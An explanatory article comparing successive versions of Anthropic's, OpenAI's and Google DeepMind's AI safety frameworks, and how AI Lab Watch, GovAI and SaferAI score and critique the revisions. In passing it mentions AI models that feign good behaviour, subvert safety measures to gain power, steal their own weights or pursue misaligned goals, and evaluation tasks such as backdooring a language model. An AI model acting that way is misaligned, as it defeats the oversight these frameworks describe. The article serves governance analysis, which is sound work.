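# Published comparisons of successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks

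## What the safety frameworks are and how two versions are compared

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if a test gives a worrying result. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework (PF) that December, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) in May 2024.

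The companies keep revising these documents, and a small group of outside readers checks whether each company now promises more or less than before. Zach Stein-Perlman does this for AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the companies' safety practices. The others include the Midas Project, a watchdog group; SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies' risk management; GovAI, a research centre on AI governance; and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, is more closely connected to the documents than the others, because the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) credits METR with introducing this kind of policy.

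### What a framework contains

The core of a framework is a set of capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), also a second version, has two thresholds for each area it tracks. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the "High" threshold if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. In every area, the framework counts only "severe harm," which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

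The company uses tests, usually called evaluations, to find out how close a model is to a threshold. Under the second version of Anthropic's framework, the company is to test models without their safety training, because a model that refuses dangerous requests may not show what it can do.

Safeguards are measures to stop people from misusing or stealing a model and to stop the model itself from acting harmfully. Anthropic sorted them into numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In October 2024, all its models were at ASL-2, the baseline. ASL-3 added further safeguards, including protection against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) by criminal groups and most other non-state attackers.

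Outside readers closely watch two kinds of clause, pause commitments and marginal-risk clauses. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready. OpenAI's second framework requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A marginal-risk clause lets a company lower its safeguards when a competitor already poses the same risk without them. Anthropic put one in a footnote in 2024, reasoning that its own addition to the risk would then be small. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation.

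The rest of each framework covers governance. Under Anthropic's second version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model falls short of a threshold. If they choose to deploy the model, they must first share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic also consults on changes to the policy. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process.

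A framework also needs a rule for how it can be changed. Under Anthropic's 2024 rule, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The company must publish the new text before it takes effect and record what it changed in a changelog. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, keeps that process but lets the company publish the new text on the day it takes effect.

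### Why a loosened clause matters

Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0, calls its policy a "voluntary framework". The company that makes the promises also interprets them and can amend them. Under Anthropic's second version, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive decides what the company does where the text is unintentionally ambiguous. Outsiders who want to hold a company to its safety promises rely mostly on these texts, and a promise gives them much less assurance if the company can withdraw it shortly before it becomes difficult to keep.

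OpenAI's actions in August 2026 show why comparing versions of a framework matters. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on 7 August the company said it was pausing internal work on Astra, then an unreleased model, until that work met stricter security controls. OpenAI's evaluations suggested that Astra might meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. By 18 August the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which contains that threshold. It presented its new measures as part of a wider tightening of standards, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. That may well be right, and readers can check by comparing the old Critical clause with the new one.

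Critics also use revisions as evidence about a company's character. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy positions. Calvin complains about chip design and compute deals, and alleges that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

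### The versions

By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy. Its website has a dated list of versions (Anthropic, 2026), and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* ends with a changelog that goes back to 2023. The dates match for every version that appears in both. OpenAI has numbered only one revision. When it placed Astra at the Critical level in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, its description of that level still matched the 2025 text. Google DeepMind had reached a third version by September 2025, the last date covered by its rows in the table below.

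| Date | Company | Version | Main changes, by the company's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | RSP 1.0 | Initial version |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | PF (beta) | Initial version |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | FSF 1 | Initial version |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | RSP 2.0 | New capability thresholds; less prescriptive tests and safeguards; longer interval between assessments |
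| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | FSF 2 | Security recommendations for each threshold; an approach to deceptive models |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | RSP 2.1 | New weapons threshold concerning state programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | PF 2 | New division into tracked and research categories; self-improvement tracked separately |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | RSP 2.2 | More kinds of insider outside the scope of ASL-3 security |
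| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | FSF 3 | New threshold for harmful manipulation |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.0 | Comprehensive rewrite, with safety roadmaps and regular Risk Reports |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.1 | Clearer AI research threshold; statement that Anthropic may pause in other cases too |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.2 | Power for the Trust to request external review and approve the reviewers |
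| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.3 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.4 | AI research threshold revised again; fully unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 staff instead of all regular-clearance staff |

The last column is only a starting point, since outside readers have found changes that the changelogs leave out.

### The steps of a comparison

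A reader starts by matching clauses, passages that each state a single promise, definition or procedure. For each clause in the old version, the reader looks for whatever serves the same purpose in the new one. Anthropic's website offers redlines, copies that show the edits, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It lists none for 2.0 or 3.0, the two big rewrites, where a reader would need one most. The same term can also mean different things in different versions. In version 1, "ASL" could mean a class of models or a set of safeguards, but since version 2 it has meant only the safeguards.

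After matching the passages, the reader quotes both and describes the difference in neutral words. Quoting matters because a paraphrase can easily imply a verdict. The reader then gives the change a direction label, judging whether it makes the clause stronger, weaker, vaguer or no different. A workable test for "weaker" is whether the new wording allows everything the old wording allowed and also something the old wording ruled out. "Vaguer" fits when it is no longer possible to tell whether a given action would break the promise. Finally, the reader judges how much the change matters and whether the company was right to make it.

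To make a scorecard, an analyst chooses a fixed set of criteria and awards points or grades to a company or its framework, so a revision shows up only as a change in the score.

### A worked example: how often Anthropic must test

Anthropic changed its testing interval between versions 1 and 2 of its framework. Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) set the two clauses side by side in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post from the time of the release.

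Version 1 required an evaluation "after every 4x jump in effective compute", even during training, and another "every 3 months" to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute measures progress from both raw computation and better algorithms. A 4x jump is the improvement Anthropic would get by training the earlier model with four times the computation.

Version 2 divides the same work into two stages. Anthropic will "routinely" make a preliminary assessment to determine whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model meets that standard if effective compute has risen fourfold or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements, measured in calendar time, have accumulated. Only then must the company carry out a comprehensive assessment, although the Responsible Scaling Officer may order one at any time.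 The testing and the decision that follows should "ideally" take no more than about a month.

The new clause keeps the factor of four, lengthens the interval from three months to six, and replaces a duty to evaluate with a duty to check whether an evaluation is due. In its changelog, Anthropic says it "adjusted" the interval, a word that doesn't show whether the interval got longer or shorter. Stein-Perlman called the new clause weaker and objected mainly to the word "routinely". He wanted a flat commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

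A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the update, replied that this made no sense. As the employee read it, Stein-Perlman had just said that the policy required an assessment at least every six months, and was now asking for the same thing. Stein-Perlman answered with an example in which "routinely" means every two months. If a check takes place 5.5 months after the last comprehensive assessment, six months have not yet passed, so a new assessment becomes due only at the next check, at 7.5 months. With the month for testing, the results arrive after 8.5 months. More generally, the wait for a new assessment to become due can be six months plus nearly the full interval between checks, and version 2 doesn't limit that interval.

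Stein-Perlman has the stronger argument about the wording. The section on preliminary assessments doesn't specify how often they happen, and the employee's summary describes what Anthropic presumably meant. Stein-Perlman granted that the intention was "surely no more than 6 months", but he was annoyed that he could no longer write down a clear commitment when comparing companies. He also judged the policy by what he called the LeCun test, after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts the catastrophic risks. He uses the test to judge whether the text would be enough if other companies adopted it, or whether it constrains Anthropic much. A clause fails the test if it depends on the good intentions of the people who wrote it.

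Version 2 is weaker than version 1 even without the argument over "routinely", because a company that tests every five months, with models that have gained less than 4x between tests, would comply with version 2 but violate version 1.

### Weaker, but was it worse?

Stein-Perlman thought that six months "seems fine for now". A clause can be weaker than the one it replaced and still be fine. A reader can tell that it is weaker by comparing the two texts, but whether it is fine depends on facts outside them, such as how dangerous current models are, how fast they improve between tests, and how good the tests are.

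Anthropic defended the change in its changelog by saying that the three-month schedule pushed teams towards frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones. On its website, but not in the changelog, it disclosed that the latest round had finished three days after the deadline. It said that the delay produced better evaluations and that it was extending the interval to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This is all the company's own account, and it can be interpreted in two ways. The tests may have been poor because the deadline was too tight, which would be a reason to allow more time. Or the company may have put too little effort into testing, in which case a longer deadline would not help much.

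The testing interval also worked together with a neighbouring clause. Version 1 called for a 6x buffer in effective compute between a model that passed its tests and the dangerous level. With a test after every 4x increase, a model that had just passed could not use up its buffer before the next test if the estimates were sound. Version 2 dropped the buffer figure because, Anthropic said, the science of evaluation could not support so precise a number. That is a fair point, but removing the figure weakens the case for the longer interval, and a reader who compared only the interval clauses would miss this.

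Stein-Perlman's approval was conditional. He wrote that once models are closer to being dangerous and progress is faster, people should be uncomfortable with a company that relies on tests from up to six months earlier when it could test the final model before release. He also saw a drawback to testing before every release, which causes delay and tempts companies to rush the tests. His view that the change was acceptable could therefore become outdated, although his label for its direction would still apply because the two texts stay the same.

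Analysts often conflate "weaker" with "worse", and readers who see only "weaker" in a summary tend to assume "worse". One commenter in the same discussion distinguished the two. The commenter thought the update was meant to set when an assessment must start, whereas version 1 had implied a date by which it must finish, which is awkward when nobody knows how long the testing will take. The commenter called the change "very reasonable", but added that Anthropic could no longer quite claim to do a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

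## The first scoring schemes: AI Lab Watch, GovAI and SaferAI

Outsiders introduced three schemes for scoring AI companies on safety before Anthropic published the second version of its safety framework in October 2024. Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in April. GovAI's grading rubric, by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, followed in September, and SaferAI released its first ratings on 2 October. None of the three companies had issued a second version by then, so the schemes compared companies with one another or with good practice in general.

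A scheme that does this well may still miss a revision. If Anthropic had doubled its testing interval and left the rest of its policy alone, anyone who compared the two versions would find the change within minutes, but someone who followed only the scores might never notice it.

### AI Lab Watch's scorecard

Stein-Perlman began AI Lab Watch alone. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) described it as unincorporated, unfunded and unaffiliated with any organisation. He listed actions that the leading companies could take to make AI safer, then scored the companies on them, so a company's framework was only part of the evidence. He had wanted to attract public attention, but some weeks before the launch he realised he was not on track to do so, and he went ahead largely to get feedback on what the project should be for.

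The longest critique of the points system came from a commenter at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, who thought it gave too much weight to rogue AI (systems that escape human control) and too little to biological weapons. In the training category, a company could earn twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors) as for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The commenter also complained that scalable oversight was counted three times, because work on it was likely to raise scores in two neighbouring categories as well. Whistleblower policies seemed to be worth 30% of the internal governance points, while a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee earned nothing.

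The same commenter thought the security scores looked backwards, because they put young companies ahead of large technology firms with far more experience protecting their assets. Stein-Perlman welcomed the critique but disputed some of its facts. He admitted that objective criteria based on public information could hardly capture how good a company's security was.

The commenter also objected that the scorecard gave many points for voluntary commitments, which they considered easy to break. Some criteria required a company to be using particular countermeasures already, such as checks on customers' identities, even if its current models posed little risk. A second reader wanted to give credit for a credible plan to introduce these measures once models became powerful.

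Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed here, although he didn't think fixing them would change any company's score. He suggested giving credit either for having the measure or for showing that the company was ready to introduce it at a reasonable threshold. A further reply noted that a company might then earn points just by saying it will do something later. Such statements make up a large part of any safety framework, so a scorer has to decide how many points they earn before deciding how many to deduct when a company weakens them.

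Stein-Perlman (2025) announced on 26 May 2025, in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, that he had replaced the scorecard and redone its content from scratch. The table gives the categories, weights and scores that AI Lab Watch (2025) published for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that July. The site also gave Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek overall scores of 5% or less.

| Category | What Stein-Perlman looked for | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
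|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous capabilities; preparation to check how models will act when the stakes are high | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Scheming risk prevention | Preparation for models that feign good behaviour and subvert safety measures to gain power | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | Published research on extreme risks; mentoring and model access for outside researchers | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
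| Misuse prevention | Preparation to stop catastrophic misuse by customers | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparation for extreme security | Preparation to protect weights and code from the most capable attackers | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing risk information | Openness about incidents, risks and capabilities | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | Plans for dangerous capabilities that arrive soon and for safety problems that prove hard | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
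| Overall | | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% |

A reader of the 2024 site complained that it gave no information about its author or his credentials. The 2025 site gave his name and included a statement that he worries about powerful AI causing an existential catastrophe. This also partly addressed the concern of the Center for AI Safety commenter, who had wanted the site to be open about its perspective.

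Stein-Perlman weighted each category by how important it was for safety at the time and how much its criteria could reveal. He called the weights and the scores on particular criteria "largely judgment calls". The weights matter less here than the earlier arguments suggest. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would get about 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%. The order would stay the same, and the totals would be within about two points of the published ones.

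The scores within each category matter more, and some readers could not tell what they meant. One commenter called it silly to base scores on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Nobody in the thread had answered three months later. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site had so many numbers when its author said he didn't "feel great" about them. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot of information. One of the site's designers added that the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

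In the trial case, the longer testing interval would fall under risk assessment. A drop of nearly four points in that category would take one point off Anthropic's overall score. If, for illustration, the interval accounted for a tenth of the category and Stein-Perlman cut Anthropic's credit for it from full marks to half, risk assessment would fall from 44% to 39% and the overall score from 27% to 26%.

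A reader could not tell from the totals alone whether that one-point drop meant Anthropic had weakened a clause or Stein-Perlman had changed his mind. Rounding can also produce a difference of that size. When a reader of the 2024 scorecard asked for adjustable weights, Stein-Perlman made a spreadsheet and found that some totals were a point higher than on the site, probably because the site rounded down. Scores from before and after the 2025 rebuild are hard to compare because they are based on different content.

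The explanations behind the scores are a better place to look for a changed clause than the scores themselves. Visitors could click on a cell to read about a company's record in that category, and Stein-Perlman said he endorsed the words more than the numbers. But the scorecard described companies as of a single date, so a visitor would also need an older copy to see what had changed.

### The commitments page and the blog

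AI Lab Watch also kept a list of the companies' safety commitments. Stein-Perlman announced it in the post *AI companies' commitments*, where he called it the best page in the site's resources section and said he intended to keep it up to date. He did not connect the list to the scorecard, so if a company withdrew a promise, he could update the list without changing any score.

He also wrote in the post that a company that identifies a good action should announce that it is taking it and, where relevant, show that it is doing so. Although people disagree about how dangerous AI is, a company can make its promises depend on warning signs, as the frameworks do. Some measures would be good if every leading company took them, but costly and ineffective if only one did. For these he proposed a conditional commitment, in which a company promises to act if it is assured that the others will too,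 and explains what would count as assurance.

A list of commitments is reliable only if each one has been read closely, as an exchange about OpenAI shows. A reader argued that the scorecard overlooked a "huge commitment" by OpenAI, which had promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, a group working on the control of future AI systems. Stein-Perlman replied that the promise covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, to be used over the following four years. Because companies' use of compute was growing exponentially, he thought the amount might be quite small by 2027. The promise could therefore be worth far less than the summary "20% of compute" suggests.

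Stein-Perlman read whole frameworks in the same way on his blog. He posted his comparison of Anthropic's first two versions on the day the second came out. Three weeks later he published *The current state of RSPs*, a reference post on the three companies' policies, which he said contained almost no new analysis. He covered OpenAI's second framework three days after the company released it, in *AI Lab Watch*, the blog's newsletter edition.

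Within AI Lab Watch, a one-clause change would be easiest to see on the blog, because he could quote the old and new wording there and give the change its own label. But the blog had no fixed checklist, so if a post doesn't mention a clause, readers can't tell whether the company left it unchanged, he thought the change trivial, or he missed it.

Stein-Perlman later doubted that tracking commitments was worth much. A forum user had seen a post accusing Anthropic of quietly backpedalling on safety, and suggested a watchdog with something like a "wall of shame". Stein-Perlman said that he was tracking such things but had no up-to-date page. He worried that public shaming would discourage companies from making promises specific enough to break, even though a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some is usually better than one that makes none. He was less concerned about clear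 violations than about policies so weak or vague that a company could comply and still be unsafe.

Another participant proposed a colour-coded table showing which companies had never promised a measure, which had promised it and which had carried it out. Stein-Perlman agreed that this would be progress, but said that nearly all the commitments were too weak or vague and that "words-about-the-future are cheap", so one ended up wanting to focus on something else.

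His argument is strong against checking compliance but weaker against comparing versions. Keeping a vague promise means little, but a reader who compares two texts can notice and report that a promise has become vague. His remark that words are easy to write applies to both, because a stricter clause adds little if the company would drop it under pressure.

His work in 2025 fits this change of mind. He launched a website on the companies' risk assessments along with the new scorecard. In June he published a post arguing that the companies' evaluation reports mostly failed to support their claims. The scorecard was up to date as of 13 July 2025, according to a copy of the site from 20 July.

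The *AI Lab Watch* newsletter seems to have gone dormant soon afterwards, though it is unclear whether this was deliberate. The newsletter directory Reletter lists 20 issues, the last a September 2025 piece on the companies' policy advocacy, but still described the newsletter as active and weekly nine months later. Its version comparisons ended before Anthropic's comprehensive rewrite of February 2026.

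### GovAI's grading rubric

GovAI's rubric is for grading the frameworks themselves. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed it so that governments, academics and civil society could judge the frameworks, identify needed improvements and encourage a race to the top among companies. It has seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make them concrete.

The credibility and robustness criteria concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company can and will follow it, and whether the people responsible for it have the means to do their job. Transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can understand and check it. A grader scores the framework on each criterion from A, the "gold standard", to F, substandard.

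The rubric has no permanent scorer. The GovAI proposal suggests three ways to apply it. In a survey, many people grade the framework separately, and the organiser combines their answers. In a Delphi study, a panel of experts grades it over several rounds, seeing the group's earlier answers and reasons before each new round. In an audit, an auditor examines the company and awards the grades, possibly with access to non-public information.

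A longer testing interval would count mainly against robustness, since a model has more time to improve unobserved, while a word like "routinely" would count against transparency. With separate letter grades, a reader could at least see in which respect the framework had become worse, which a single total can't show. But each letter covers a wide range of quality, so a framework with a B for robustness would probably keep it if the company changed only the interval.

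The grading method would also affect the result. A survey average could show smaller differences than a single letter grade, but a second survey with different respondents could produce a different average even if the text had not changed. An auditor with access to internal records could find out how often Anthropic actually makes its preliminary assessments, but would need the company's cooperation.

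A Delphi study seems best suited to a disputed clause, because the panel has to discuss what the words mean. Stein-Perlman and the Anthropic employee had a small, unplanned version of that discussion when they argued about "routinely". If the experts still disagreed after several rounds, that would be decent evidence that the clause was vague.

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI started from how older industries manage risk. Its post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* criticises the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks for not explicitly drawing on risk management literature. According to the post, all three lacked a defined risk tolerance, a quantitative or semi-quantitative risk assessment, and a systematic process for identifying risks.

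The ratings run from 0, for non-existent risk management, to 5, for strong risk management, and a company needs more than 4 to count as strong. They cover three dimensions:

- Risk identification: the company uses existing research and open-ended red teaming to find threats, then works out scenarios in enough detail to estimate how likely and how severe they are.
- Risk tolerance and analysis: the company says how much risk it accepts and translates this into capability thresholds and objectives for its safeguards. It also needs tests that would detect a model crossing a threshold.
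- Risk mitigation: the company specifies its safeguards and gives evidence that they are sufficient to meet those objectives.

SaferAI considers risk tolerance and analysis the most important dimension. It wants companies to quantify their tolerance as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. The post illustrates this with an imagined conversation about Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. One person describes a threat that could kill more than a million people. The other estimates its probability at about 5% and finds that acceptable, because the risk of doing nothing seems at least as high. The second person has therefore accepted an expected loss of at least 50,000 lives.

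SaferAI argues that a company makes the same kind of choice whenever it declares certain safeguards sufficient for a given level of capability, and that an unexplained threshold gives critics no reasoning to dispute. If the company stated its risk tolerance, critics could at least argue about the number.

One objection is that the numbers would be little better than guesses. SaferAI admits that mapping capabilities to risks is hard and that there is little public work on the modelling required. It had just begun a research project on this, with AI-enabled cyberattacks as the trial case. SaferAI mainly replies by pointing to nuclear power, where the early estimates were poor but publishing them exposed the methods to outside criticism and led to improvements. The comparison is only partly helpful, because reactor engineers could count how often pumps and valves failed, whereas AI companies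 have no comparable record of catastrophes to estimate a rate from.

Chow (2024) reported SaferAI's first results in the TIME article *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. SaferAI scored Anthropic highest, at 2.2 out of 5, which it labelled "moderate". It rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral AI "very weak", and gave xAI 0. The article first said that SaferAI had red-teamed the models itself, but a correction explained that it had assessed the companies' red-teaming procedures.

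These ratings depend heavily on what companies publish. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said that xAI scored 0 because it had published barely anything about risk management, and that SaferAI could update the grade if the company published something. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, endorsed the ratings, saying that companies should not "grade their own homework." SaferAI does the grading instead, but the companies still decide how much to publish. The scheme also left out internal governance at first, because governance affects performance on everything else in the rating and SaferAI feared counting it twice. A company could therefore weaken its board's role in approving exceptions without directly losing a point.

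The longer testing interval would fall under risk tolerance and analysis, where the testing procedure is one item among several, so it would probably change Anthropic's score by a small fraction of a point. The verbal label would change only if the score crossed into another band. Other single clauses could have a much larger effect. Every company scored lowest on risk tolerance, and none had stated a numerical tolerance, so a company might gain more by adding one well-supported sentence with a figure than by making many improvements to its procedures. A clause's effect on the score thus depends heavily on how closely it matches SaferAI's idea of risk management.

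SaferAI had a chance to try this scale on a revised framework. It promised to update its ratings as companies changed their practices, and it had not yet incorporated Anthropic's second version when it wrote its post. In 2025, SaferAI replaced the scale with 65 criteria, each scored from 0% to 100%, Semafor reported.

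## October 2024: readings of Anthropic's second policy

Anthropic's second Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 15 October 2024, almost thirteen months after the first. Anthropic retained its core promise not to train or deploy a model without safeguards to match the model's abilities, but rewrote most of the clauses that specified what the promise required. Outside readers disagreed about the result. SaferAI lowered the company's grade. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, called the new text "strictly worse". Stein-Perlman thought some clauses were weaker and others about the same, and he changed his mind about the security clause while discussing it.

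### SaferAI's lower grade

SaferAI cut Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 because it thought the thresholds and safeguards had become less precise. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argued publicly that in version 1 Anthropic had tied a threshold to a success rate on a set of tasks and had listed particular safeguards. In version 2, he said, Anthropic described the abilities it wanted to detect and the goals of its safeguards, and promised to show later that it had met those goals. He called this a "trust us to handle it appropriately" approach. He had expected the policy to become more specific as Anthropic gained experience, and he feared that the company would loosen its criteria as its models improved and competition grew.

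The cut lowered Anthropic's grade by about a seventh, but it isn't clear from the number which clauses caused the cut. In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Stein-Perlman examined, item by item, the claim that the policy was weaker.

| Clause | Stein-Perlman's answer to "weaker?" |
|---|---|
| Threshold for AI research | Yes, the threshold is "much higher" |
| Threshold for weapons assistance | "Not really", unless it now leaves out moderately sophisticated non-state groups |
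| ASL-3 deployment standard | Yes, though the changes "don't feel huge" |
| ASL-3 security standard | No, though both versions are "quite vague" |

He agreed that the policy had become vaguer overall, but he did not think version 1 had contained the precise thresholds and safeguards whose loss SaferAI regretted. The two texts support most of his answers, but his verdicts on weapons and security look too generous.

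### The threshold for automated AI research

Under version 1, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 safeguards to a model with "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", meaning the ability to gather resources, copy itself and keep running without human help. The company set the threshold at a 50% success rate on tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, with a budget of roughly $1,000 per attempt. The five example tasks included writing a simple worm that spreads to poorly protected machines and planting a backdoor in an open-source language model.

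In version 2, Anthropic turned tasks of this difficulty into a "checkpoint" and added a new threshold above it. A model reaches the threshold if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or if it causes "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", which Anthropic defines as two years of normal progress in one year.

Anthropic measures this progress by the effective compute of the world's most capable model. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computation used in training grew 4.2x a year, better algorithms contributed another 2.8x, and improvements after training another 3x. Multiplied together, these come to about 35x a year, or roughly 1,200x over two years, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000x.

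Stein-Perlman had some small objections to this definition. Nobody can observe effective compute directly, so Anthropic has to infer it from noisy benchmarks. If the company waits until it has seen a 1,000x gain over the past year, progress will by then be even faster. Anthropic partly addressed this by counting projected gains as well as observed ones. Stein-Perlman also pointed out that AI would have to more than double the pace of research. If computation keeps growing at 4.2x a year, all other improvements must supply a gain of about 300x instead of the usual 8.4x, which is 2.7 times the normal rate on a logarithmic scale.

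SaferAI compared the old replication threshold with the new research threshold, and "much higher" is clearly right for that comparison. But the two cover different abilities, and version 1 mentioned automated AI research only in a tentative sketch of ASL-4, so making it a firm threshold added to the policy. Anthropic said that a model that reached it would need at least ASL-3 security and probably more, along with a strong argument about the risk of "models pursuing misaligned goals". Stein-Perlman was slightly too harsh in complaining that, apart from a brief mention of autonomous replication, the policy said nothing about models that scheme or steal their own weights.

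The old replication threshold is closer to the new checkpoint, and here Anthropic weakened the policy. Under version 1, a model at that level needed both the security and the deployment safeguards of ASL-3. Under version 2, Anthropic only aims "to have met (or be close to meeting)" the security standard by then. Anthropic explained in the changelog that it had chosen the old trigger partly to have some threshold while it learned more. It now believed that such abilities did not call for ASL-3, but gave no evidence for this there.

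### The criticism Stein-Perlman withdrew

The 50% figure also led Stein-Perlman to mistake a score on the five example tasks for the ASL-3 threshold. Anthropic had called that score a "yellow line" in the evaluation report for its Claude 3 Opus model, so he thought the company had presented a binding limit as only a warning. He wrote that he would call this a lie, except that people at the company genuinely seemed not to understand the problem. He did not claim that the model had crossed the threshold.

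Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic employee who had argued with Stein-Perlman about "routinely", said this was only a difference in terminology. A yellow line is the score above which Anthropic can no longer rule out a dangerous ability. The red line is the dangerous ability itself, and the yellow line should lie below it. Stein-Perlman replied that version 1 clearly defined an ASL-3 model by a 50% score.

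Another commenter reread version 1 and sided mostly with Hubinger. The definition of ASL-3 refers to "the tasks listed" in an appendix, but in the appendix Anthropic calls the five tasks "examples" and "placeholders". On this reading, the threshold was half of all tasks of that kind, and the five were only a sample. The commenter saw no clear policy change, but thought the sample made a poor early warning. A model that can do exactly half of such tasks has a 50% chance of passing at most two of the five, so it could look safer than it is.

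Stein-Perlman apologised and corrected the claim everywhere he remembered making it publicly. He kept the original wording in a footnote and marked it as wrong. SaferAI's main example of lost precision used the same 50% definition. In his check, Stein-Perlman noted that another part of version 1 suggested the tasks were only illustrations.

### The threshold for weapons assistance

Version 1 had a broad threshold for misuse, which a model reached if access to it "would substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", compared with what people could do with search engines and textbooks. In version 2, Anthropic narrowed the threshold to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. The comparison is with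 people who have the online resources of 2023, funding and up to a year, but who start without specialised expertise.

The new wording specifies more precisely who receives the help, which creates the gap Stein-Perlman noticed. A model might give a novice little help but get a trained microbiologist past a difficult step. If that raised the risk of catastrophe enough, the model would need ASL-3 safeguards under version 1 but not under version 2.

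The change on cyberattacks is bigger, though his item-by-item check doesn't include it. The old threshold covered catastrophic misuse of any kind. Version 2 put cyber operations on a list of abilities that "require significant investigation", without a threshold or required safeguards. A model that made catastrophic cyberattacks much easier would have triggered ASL-3 under the old policy, but under version 2 Anthropic would study it and decide later. Anthropic explained that it did not yet know where to set the threshold, and that the same abilities might help defenders. That is a reasonable argument for delay, but the new clause is still weaker than the old one.

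The new threshold is firmer in one respect. Under version 1, Anthropic could move a model back to ASL-2 if dangerous information became more widely available. Version 2 uses a fixed 2023 baseline, so information that spreads later does not make a model count as safer. Anthropic also keeps a detailed list of the weapons capabilities that concern it, which it treats as sensitive and plans to share with government AI safety institutes and an industry forum. The list may contain some of the precision that SaferAI wanted, but the public cannot check it.

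### The ASL-3 deployment standard

Version 1 required that, before Anthropic deployed an ASL-3 model, world-class experts red-team it and fail to get information that "significantly enables catastrophic misuse". Anthropic expected them to spend "at least many dozens of hours" on each topic. It also promised to keep the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days and to patch dangerous vulnerabilities promptly.

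Under version 2, red-teaming must show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" that "greatly increases" their ability to cause catastrophic harm. In a footnote, Anthropic declined to set a number of hours or a pass mark for this testing. Version 2 also replaced 30 days of log retention with "any necessary retention of logs". The change from "significantly" to "greatly" seems to let Anthropic tolerate models giving attackers somewhat more help, although neither word has a fixed meaning.

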